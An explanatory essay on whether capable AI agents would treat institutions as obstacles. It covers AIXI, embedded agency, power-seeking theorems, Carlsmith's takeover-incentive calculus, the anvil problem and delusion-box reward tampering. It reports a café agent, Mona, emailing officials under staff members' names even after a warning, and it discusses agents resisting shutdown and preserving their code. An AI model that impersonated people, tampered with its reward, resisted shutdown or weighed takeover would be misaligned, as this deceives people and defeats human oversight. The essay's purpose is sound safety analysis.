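# Would an advanced AI agent optimise human institutions from outside or see itself as part of them?

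## The question and the picture of an agent outside its world

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on its observations and goals. Much of the argument over advanced AI concerns what a very capable agent would do to human institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, roles and shared expectations, such as courts, markets and property. In one familiar picture, the agent stands apart from these institutions and treats them as objects to rearrange for its goals. Writers seldom state this picture outright. The phrase "external-optimiser assumption" describes it but is not an established term.

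Every agent that anyone has built, though, is inside the world. Its hardware sits in a building, somebody pays for its electricity, and the people it deals with can observe it and respond. Pace and Noosphere89 say in *Embedded Agency*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that a theory of rational agents has to allow for the agents being inside the world they are trying to affect. It is harder to say how much this fact changes, because an agent could be in the world without including itself in its model of the world, or could know that it is part of the world and still regard the tax code as an obstacle.

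### A permit for outdoor tables

Suppose an AI agent runs a café and wants to put tables on the pavement, which requires a permit that a public office may refuse. The agent can fill in the form and wait, lobby the council for a looser rule, or corrupt the process, for example by bribing a clerk.

Something close to this has happened, without the bribe. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real tools and real money, opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, does nearly everything else. According to The New Indian Express' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, its instructions were to try to run the place profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. Mona applied to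 the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), recounts that the police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit.

Three questions about such an agent are easily confused. One is whether it is physically inside its world. Mona, the AI that runs a Stockholm café, is, and its own computation is one of the costs it has to manage. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of them the cost of Mona's tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes, which its operator pays for) matches or exceeds the day's revenue.

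Another question is whether the agent models itself as part of its world. A self-model is an agent's representation of its own workings, future actions or place in the world, and it can be accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others. Mona, the AI running a café in Stockholm, worked out that it could not brew coffee and advertised for baristas. It then offered the candidates in-person interviews at the café before switching to the telephone, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian news report. Mona was always part of the world, with servers and bills, but that did not give it a reliable picture of its place there.

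The remaining question is whether the agent treats institutions as binding on it or only as means and obstacles. A participant here is an agent that acts in a role within an institution and takes the institution's rules into account as rules that apply to itself. tportal reports that when Mona sought an alcohol licence, it emailed public offices under the names of Andon Labs staff because it reasoned that officials would take a request more seriously if it came from a real person. After a warning, it promised to stop but soon sent another message under a different colleague's name. Mona made a fair estimate of how seriously Swedish officials would take an AI, and used it to justify hiding that it was one.

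The episode does not establish that Mona had a settled attitude. A language model can lose track of a promise, and nothing shows that Mona weighed a rule and dismissed it. But an agent can evidently have an accurate self-model and still evade the rules. A better self-model might even have helped Mona evade them.

Mona also had no role to take on. Much of Swedish business relies on BankID, a digital identification system that Mona could not use. It therefore chose suppliers that did not ask for BankID, and for that reason alone signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices. When it could not avoid BankID, as with tax filings, it asked humans for help. An agent can take rules as binding on itself only if it has a position they apply to, such as applicant, employee or representative of a firm, and institutions differ in whether they offer an AI agent any such position.

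*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) gives a usable account of what such positions consist of. It describes institutions through norms, roles and obligations, and lists what an institutional arrangement distributes: access to knowledge, practical powers, duties, burdens of evidence, and chances to contest decisions and revise procedures. In the permit example, the police have the power to refuse, while the applicant has the burden of showing what the street will look like and can try again after a refusal. The paper also separates an external view of an organisation, as a single actor that consumes and produces things, from an internal view, as an arrangement of roles that people fill. A permit applicant can see the office externally, as something that turns forms into permits at some rate, or internally, as a set of people who have duties towards the applicant and are owed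 duties in return.

The agent's behaviour in getting a permit will not settle which view it takes. An agent indifferent to the law may fill in the form because doing so is easy and corruptible clerks are rare. Lobbying is ambiguous too, since firms and citizens often lobby as members of the society whose rules they want to change. Even a bribe doesn't prove an outsider's attitude, because people who plainly belong to an institution also break its rules. The difference between the two views is clearest when a bribe would be safe and profitable. A participant then still has a reason not to pay it, even if other reasons sometimes outweigh that one, while an agent that sees the rule only as an obstacle has none.

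### The loop and the formula

The mathematics of decision-making gives an exact form to the picture of an agent outside its world. Theorists divide everything into the agent and its environment, which is whatever lies on the other side of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent sends out an action, the environment sends back a percept, and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines a percept as an observation paired with a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes as a function from the sequence of past actions and perceptions to the next action.

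A café manager fits the scheme without much forcing. Emails, orders and application forms are actions, the replies are observations, and the day's profit could serve as the reward. (Mona works from written instructions, so the profit figure is a stand-in for what it was told to pursue.)

Drawing a line between an agent and its environment doesn't by itself place the agent outside the world, just as an accountant can record what enters and leaves one department without supposing that it is separate from the rest of the company. The stronger commitment comes from how the agent models its environment. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* uses the same mathematical object, a set of probabilities for percepts given actions, for both the true environment and the agent's model of it. Such a model gives a probability for the reply that the police will send if the agent submits the form,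 but none for the agent submitting it, because actions are inputs to the model and not events it predicts.

The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, meaning all those whose responses a computer program could generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its decision rule in a single line. Using one letter, $x$, for a whole percept makes the line a little shorter:

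$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program, one candidate for what the environment might be.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the string of percepts that comes out when it runs $q$ with the agent's actions from cycle 1 to cycle $m$ as input.
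- $x_i$ is the percept of cycle $i$, made up of an observation and the reward $r_i$, and $x_{1:m}$ is the string of percepts from the first cycle to the last. The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs whose output matches the percepts in question, so a program drops out once it conflicts with what the agent has seen.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. One extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.
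- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ the last one. The large round brackets hold the total reward from now to the end.
- Each $\sum$ over an $x$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what has arrived by then. They alternate because acting and observing alternate.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest resulting value, and $a_k$ is that action, the one AIXI takes now.

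The environment $q$ includes the licensing office, the clerk, the statute on pavement seating, the police and the voters who might want the statute changed. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, note that the environments AIXI considers include complex ones containing biological intelligences, assuming a computer could simulate them. The theory therefore includes institutions, but as part of the environment, in the same term as the weather.

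A small invented example shows the effect of that placement. Suppose AIXI runs the café and has one move left, so that $k = m$, and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In the shorter program, the office grants any complete application. In the other, which is three bits longer, the office checks the sketch against the street and refuses. The shorter program therefore gets 8 times the weight, and AIXI gives its application an 8/9 chance of success. If the permit is worth 90 points of reward, applying is worth 80 on average. Now suppose both programs also include a clerk who will grant the permit for a bribe that reduces the reward by 5 points. Bribing the clerk is worth 85, so AIXI does it. If both programs also include an auditor who always discovers the bribe, lets the permit stand and imposes a fine of 20 points, bribing is worth only 65, so AIXI applies instead.

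The law against bribery affected that calculation only through an auditor and a fine. If AIXI had more moves left, it would evaluate lobbying the same way, as an action that gives up some reward now and changes what the office does later.

Boer and Sileno object to this style of model on related grounds. They argue that treating agent and environment as two programs that exchange symbols accounts for learning by induction from examples, but not for learning through interaction with other agents, where people share a vocabulary, argue, and give one another instructions and rules. A defender of the framework can answer that the agent observes a rule as it observes anything else, and that a good enough predictor will learn what follows from breaking it. This seems right about prediction, but it treats the rule only as a fact about what other people will do, and a participant's relation to a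 rule includes more than that.

AIXI also shows, more clearly than Mona does, how an agent can be physically in the world without modelling itself. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, "let loose in our society". Its reward combines its own condition, such as battery level, with rewards and punishments from teachers. The behaviours he lists for study include manipulating or threatening a teacher to get more reward, though he stresses that the robot's conduct would probably depend on its upbringing and that most of these questions are unexplored. The robot would be physically part of society and could learn that a flat battery is bad for its reward, but in 2012 Hutter left open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself. Genewein and colleagues are firmer on one point, that AIXI cannot consider itself as embedded in the environment.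 Its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so its own implementation is never among them. Several of AIXI's known failures stem from this gap, and they credit Meulemans and colleagues with a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses it.

Nobody can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and today's systems. AIXI is still a useful example because it makes the boundary between agent and world explicit, while informal talk of an AI that rearranges society from outside can be vague about where the outside is.

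### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) names both kinds of agent. The one outside its world is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the controller and the screen, so to him it is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. Because he is not in the game, he does not have to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

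Emmy lives in the world she is trying to optimise and has no controller for acting on it from outside. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that another would have been worse. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can reason about and improve herself, but some part of her might also start working against the rest.

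Alexei is a dualistic agent, modelled as separate from his environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about and acts on. AIXI is the theory that describes Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using it as "a bit of a foil", but they add that the same dualistic assumptions appear throughout the best current theories of rational agency, and that no comparable theory of Emmy exists. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men worked, says that AIXI represents its environment as if it came with a slot for the agent to fit into.

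Alexei applies for the permit by pressing a button. Emmy's position is more complicated. The clerk may have read about agents like her and changed the form because of it. A copy of her may be submitting the same sketch for the café next door. The city considering her application may also have a say in whether she keeps operating.

Demski and Garrabrant sort the obstacles to a theory of Emmy into four areas, which they regard as aspects of a single problem. In decision theory, the problem is how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is part of the world it is reasoning about. In embedded world-models, it is how an agent can represent a world that contains it and is much larger than it is. Robust delegation is the problem of building, or growing into, a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts,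 including any optimisers it starts by accident, from pursuing their own goals.

None of the four is about law or government, and Emmy has no built-in attitude to rules. A finished theory of embedded agency would let her understand that she, the café and the police station are parts of one system, but she would still be trying to optimise that system, and she might or might not pay the clerk. Concluding that she would respect institutions requires a further premise, either that breaking the rules would have bad consequences for her or that the rules and roles are part of what makes her the agent she is.

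There are three positions on that premise. Some hold that a capable agent would treat institutions as part of its environment, because money, security and influence help with almost any goal (the thesis of instrumental convergence) and institutions can both provide and block them. Others grant that the agent may care only about its own goals but expect it to work within law and property anyway, because dealing with people and other agents on settled terms serves its goals better than conflict does. A third group rejects the premise, arguing that an agent formed by a society's language, records and practices already belongs to that society and acts as a participant in its institutions.

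## The case that a capable agent would treat institutions as part of its environment

Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this position in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system the same few tendencies. Such a system will model and improve itself, protect its goals from modification and itself from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

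His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to stop its owner from unplugging it, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It will do this without ill will, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess includes no concern for anyone it hurts while collecting them.

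The lecture does not discuss law as such, but Omohundro's remarks on barriers easily extend to it. If designers lock a system out of its own code, and changing the code would serve its goals, the system will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it may build other agents to make the change. The lecture does discuss markets, as a pressure on the agent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles, and competitors can profit from such confusion. Competition therefore pushes agents towards consistent preferences, which makes them better at pursuing their goals but not necessarily more law-abiding.

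Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could therefore know a legal system better than any judge and not care about it at all. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, an agent that plans very well might lack the ability to grasp them.

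The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Bostrom's paper treats institutions as conditions that affect which actions serve an agent's goals. He dislikes the word "drive" because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing is a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. Similarly, an agent that wants partners to trust it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. But a superintelligence without significant rivals, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could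 set global policy alone, and no institution could make trouble for it as a tax office can for a person. If an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would take what Bostrom calls a "sinister turn".

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that several AIs might form something like a civilisation, with property rights and courts of a sort, but argue that humans would still not be safe in it. People never respected the property of dodos, they argue, and whatever legal protection animals have depends on human values and tastes. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to resist. An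 AI that took human property would not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a farmer does not get one for taking a hen's eggs.

On this account, an AI might participate in AI institutions and accept those institutions' rules as binding on itself, but treat human institutions as part of its environment, since a disposition to follow rules need not extend to everyone's rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founding law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. They argue that nobody could predict when a revolution would come, but that the mice would very likely end up with little or no real power. The comparison supports the claim that owners need some means of keeping what they own. But it assumes the gap in ability from the start, and the mice do not run the city's power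 stations or train its human inhabitants, whereas people do run power stations and train AIs. It therefore describes a world in which AIs no longer depend on people better than it explains how such a world would come about.

### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in quite this form, but its parts are common to all of them:

1. The agent's goals concern outcomes, meaning how the world turns out.
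2. Institutions affect those outcomes.
3. An agent that can evade or change an institution will do so whenever that serves its goals better than compliance.
4. The more capable the agent, the more often evading or changing the institution will serve its goals better.

If all four hold, a sufficiently capable agent obeys a law only while obedience pays. It may obey for years.

Few people would dispute that institutions affect outcomes. The earlier café example illustrates the claim about capability. The permit was worth 90 points, an honest application was worth 80, and a bribe was worth 85 if nobody discovered it and 65 if an auditor did. Once the agent can conceal the bribe well enough that the chance of discovery is below one in four, bribery has a higher expected score than applying honestly.

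However, an agent that gets better at hiding bribes probably also gets better at filling in forms. If it became certain of approval, the honest application would be worth the full 90, and no bribe could match that. Greater capability favours breaking the rules only if it improves the results of breaking them faster than the results of following them. There is some reason to expect this for the goals that worry Bostrom, because an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always use more matter and energy, and other people own much of what it would need. The case is much less clear for an agent that wants one café to do well.

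### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and its action in each state determines how likely each possible next state is. They keep the layout of the states fixed, vary the reward for each state, and ask which actions are best under most of the resulting reward functions.

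Their measure of power is an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a given state:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

- $s$ is the state the agent is in, and $R$ is a reward function, which gives every state a number.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
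- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about later rewards.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over already being in $s$.
- The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent can make one permanent choice among nine states, the POWER is 9/10.

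The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death has the highest value in only two of them. In both cases, swapping death's value with that of the cherry or the apple makes survival the better choice.

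Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If one action's options include a copy of every option another action offers, then, under conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They also prove that agents maximising long-run average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay for ever. Shutdown is often such a state, and the agent cannot leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it.

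The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimality requirement with retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of those settings leads it to the larger set. A procedure that always picks the same action is not retargetable.

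Turner and Tadepalli connect this with capability through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard because rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for such games, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so none of the reward changes they consider can send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, so changing the rewards can send it to more places. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. This conjecture is about the closest the mathematics comes to supporting the premise about capability.

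None of this implies a takeover, and Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. The full argument needs many more premises. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six, which Thorstad labels and restates in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. They include three claims on which theorems about decision processes have no bearing: that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

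The theorems also count reward functions without predicting which one a developer will use. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith borrows Ben Garfinkel's comparison that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives well enough.

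Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Where enforcement works, keeping options open may well mean obeying the law, since a café with a valid permit and a clean record has more options than one under investigation. The theorems give reason to expect subversion only where it leaves the agent with more options.

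### No outside is needed

The four premises can all hold for an agent that knows it is inside the world. Several of Omohundro's drives make more sense for such an agent. His chess robot resists being unplugged because it knows that it runs on a machine that needs power. AIXI cannot reason that way, because its model of the world never includes AIXI.

Omohundro also treats an agent's utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, as something physically stored in the world. This leads to an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, to his rule that agents protect their goals. An agent in a conflict might add a desire to retaliate, even to its own detriment, to its utility function and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. To do that, it must understand that others can examine it as an object. The orthogonality thesis does not depend on dualism either. In *General Purpose Intelligence*,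 Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as impractical ideals like AIXI and as physically possible agents in the real world.

An agent might know that a court can freeze its accounts, that officials are studying its behaviour and that its servers are subject to local law. It can take all of this into account in its plans and still judge courts, officials and laws only by their effects on its goals. The "external" in the external-optimiser assumption then describes the agent's attitude to institutions, since the agent itself operates inside them. This may make its plans harder to carry out, because institutions respond to agents that try to steer them.

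### Goals that are not only about outcomes

The argument has to assume that the agent's goals concern only outcomes, because an agent that cares about outcomes could want its café to prosper and also want never to pay a bribe.

Omohundro's argument from consistency does not rule this out. He relies on a theorem that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. But an agent can consistently rank every future in which it pays a bribe below every future in which it does not. Competitors might outbid it for permits, but they could not lead it through a series of trades that left it where it started with less money. Bostrom weakens the argument further by observing that an agent loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent if it expects no clever bookies or refuses to bet.

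Carlsmith's framework requires only that some part of the agent's motivation concern outcomes; other parts can work like prohibitions. He mentions OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives the company's models both rules and general goals, though he adds that a model's actual motives may have little to do with it. The framework also requires a long enough time horizon. If an AI cares only about delivering coffee within five minutes, and taking over the world would take longer than that, it gains nothing by trying. Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future, when developers mostly have reason to build systems that care about something like next year's profits.

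The main reply is that people want AI agents for their results. A company that trains an agent to make a profit is training it to care about an outcome, and any prohibitions it adds may have gaps. Carlsmith describes this as a worry about the "nearest unblocked neighbor", where an agent with a firm rule against lying finds a deception that its own definition of lying does not cover. An agent might also have a rule against killing but none against designing a successor that kills, as in Omohundro's proxy agent example.

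This argument is convincing when a rule is imposed on an agent whose goals conflict with it, but less so when the agent cares about the rule's purpose, because that agent would have no reason to look for loopholes. Bostrom accepts that such an agent is possible, but in 2012 he thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi. That was a guess about engineering made before language models, which developers train first on human writing. Turner and Tadepalli add that the reward used in training need not describe the goal the trained system ends up with, which could count for or against the argument.

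### One agent or many

The argument so far assumes a single agent with one set of goals. One objection is that advanced AI will more likely consist of many systems with different goals, none of which would confront human institutions alone. An AI that tried to seize a government's powers would have to deal with other AIs, the firms and governments that use them, and everyone else who relies on the existing order. A single system may also be divided. Omohundro remarks that when an agent with many components behaves irrationally, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each behaving rationally.

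Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as a sphere of colonies expanding at a fraction of the speed of light, concern a singleton, an agent with no powerful rivals. If rivals have already secured the available resources, a latecomer may have nothing left to take. Bostrom also admits that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

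*If Anyone Builds It* disputes the view in *The case for AI property rights* that fear of being next would deter AIs from expropriating people. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible, though hard to predict, that one AI would make a breakthrough and dominate the rest. Several AIs might instead merge, or build a joint successor to represent their combined goals. If they stayed separate, they could inspect one another's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Humans could not join deals that relied on these methods, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

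Their answer explains why humans might be left out better than it shows that the AIs would be united. Mind-reading among AIs is a conjecture, and they do not explain how it would work. They also treat any collection of AI systems as a single AI if its parts are not in serious competition with one another. By that definition, a million copies of one model are a single AI if their aims do not conflict, but the objection from disunity is about whether their aims would conflict.

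### When taking over is not easy

Carlsmith's framework is most useful for weighing the downsides of a takeover attempt for an AI. It sorts the conditions for a rational attempt into three groups. First, the AI must be able to plan, let its plans drive its behaviour, carry them out coherently, and include takeover among the plans it considers. Second, it must care about outcomes over a long enough period. Third, its incentives must favour the attempt over everything else it could do.

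Those incentives depend on how much the AI would gain by succeeding, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how strongly the AI objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. Carlsmith treats the AI as weighing these roughly by expected value, so a simplified version fits on one line. Let $S$ be the value of success, $F$ the value of failure, $B$ the value of the best peaceful alternative, $c$ the weight of the AI's objections to the means, and $p$ its chance of success. It will make the attempt if

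$$p\,S + (1-p)\,F - c > B, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{B + c - F}{S - F}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 60. If it has no objection to the means, it would make the attempt only if its chance of success were above 60 percent. An objection worth 20 points raises that threshold to 80 percent. If the peaceful alternative is worth only 5 and the AI has no objection, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

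Carlsmith objects that the classic argument mostly assumes a $p$ close to 1. On this assumption, the AI can take over very easily and by many routes, so it can ignore the prospect of failure, a small gain is enough to tempt it, and if it objects to one route it can take another. He says the situation looks extremely scary if the assumption is right. But if the AI has a substantial chance of failing, or can succeed only by hacking data centres or lying to people, then moderate objections to hacking and lying might be enough to stop it, even if training instils them imprecisely. He admits that his own 2021 report somewhat neglected these trade-offs.

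In reply, a commenter on the essay at the AI Alignment Forum guesses that AIs would value the peaceful alternative at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with human ones. Matthew Barnett, in another comment on the essay, argues that violent takeover has disadvantages compared with gaining power lawfully, even for agents that do not share human values. The two commenters disagree about how large $B$ is relative to $S$, and nobody has measured either for such an AI.

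Defenders of the classic argument can also say that a takeover will become more likely to succeed as AI improves, and that extremely powerful systems are the ones to worry about in the end. An AI that is 99 percent sure of success, values success at 100 and failure at 0, and has no objection to the means would prefer takeover to a peaceful alternative worth 98. Carlsmith thinks the defenders may be right but holds that the weaker systems that come first still matter a great deal, because people could use them for alignment research, cybersecurity, and perhaps coordination.

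## What goes wrong when an agent reasons as if it were outside the world

An agent deciding whether to break a rule has to estimate what might happen to it afterwards. People could fine it, edit its code, cut its power or wipe the machine it runs on. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has trouble accounting for interference with its code or hardware because its model of the world leaves out AIXI itself. Some of the resulting failures are supported by proofs and others by thought experiments, and at least one is less certain than commonly believed.

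### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl, a cut-down version that a computer could in principle run, would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The AI Alignment Forum's entry on the *Anvil Problem* traces this mistake to the way AIXI plans.

AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best available action in every future cycle. Suppose one of the actions drops an anvil on the computer that runs AIXI. The programs AIXI uses to model possible worlds can predict what the camera would show next, even a black picture and a reward of zero. They can't predict that AIXI will choose badly from then on, because they produce only observations and rewards, while the formula produces the choices. If a program that still fits the evidence predicts a large reward for dropping the anvil, AIXI may drop it, and its calculation will not include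 the damage to its own ability to choose.

Yudkowsky's "will" is stronger than this argument supports, since AIXI could avoid anvils without understanding what they would do to it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that the probabilities in this theory can add up to less than one, because the interaction between agent and environment may stop at some point. If AIXI gave enough weight to worlds where its inputs stop after the anvil lands, and counted the missing inputs as zero reward, it would leave the anvil alone.

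Training might also help. Hutter has suggested that a person watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does the right thing. *The Problem with AIXI* considers a punishment button that the person presses as soon as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, because AIXI can't learn anything once the anvil has destroyed it. AIXI would learn that lifting anvils lowers its reward when a trainer is watching, but it would stay confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. That training would be a poor guide to other dangers, such as floods and power cuts, or to times when the trainer is absent.

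The failure is clearer when the damage is partial. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for cleaning a room, but on nine visits in ten it wrecks something instead and loses 20. A visit is then worth −17 points on average. A robot that reasons like AIXI keeps going back in because it expects 10 points every time. It plans to clean properly, and it predicts everything except its own choices.

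Wyeth offers this example in place of an older one from Nate Soares. In Soares's example, an agent can open a box of prizes by doing a very long calculation, but a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI could not foresee that thinking harder would heat it up. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI would learn the connection between its calculations and the temperature from experience, as it would any other regularity, and would go wrong only if the heat changed its decisions.

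Wyeth and Hutter have a patch for that case too. At every step, the agent works out what it would have chosen at each point in the past and compares this with what it did. It then treats any difference as something the world did to its actions, which AIXI can learn about. The patched agent still has no concept of being a computer and has learned only that in some situations its choices don't take effect.

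### The delusion box

In AIXI's formula, reward comes from the environment, but a real machine receives it through a wire or a file, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with either. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. They place the box between an inner world and the agent's senses. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the inner world and a small program to the box, which runs the program on whatever the inner world sends back. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe that it does.

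They compare four agents, all built on the pattern of AIXI but with different aims:

- The reinforcement learner maximises reward. It programs the box to report the highest possible reward in every cycle.
- The goal-seeker scores once, when its observations match a goal, and prefers to score sooner. It has the box show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeker scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something monotonous.
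- The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Data that it wrote itself would tell it little about the inner world, so it does not make a habit of using the box.

For the reinforcement learner, a short calculation shows when it gives in. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than $P$, since the box pays 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn full reward in a world with no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

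$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work gives in by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box. One that expects nine-tenths may hold out until it is about 91 percent sure.

A café agent rewarded for the profit figure in a spreadsheet could do the same by editing the spreadsheet. This failure differs from the anvil case because the agent may have an excellent model of the spreadsheet and its own access to it. The problem is that its goal concerns its inputs rather than the café, and a better self-model would help it find the file to edit.

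Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the inner world read and rewrite their code. They add a survival agent as a benchmark, whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. In a simplified case, the reinforcement learner's code can either stay the same or turn into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. The agent can give itself full reward in every cycle while its original code runs, but gets none once the simpleton takes over. It must therefore preserve its code to keep its reward, so the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

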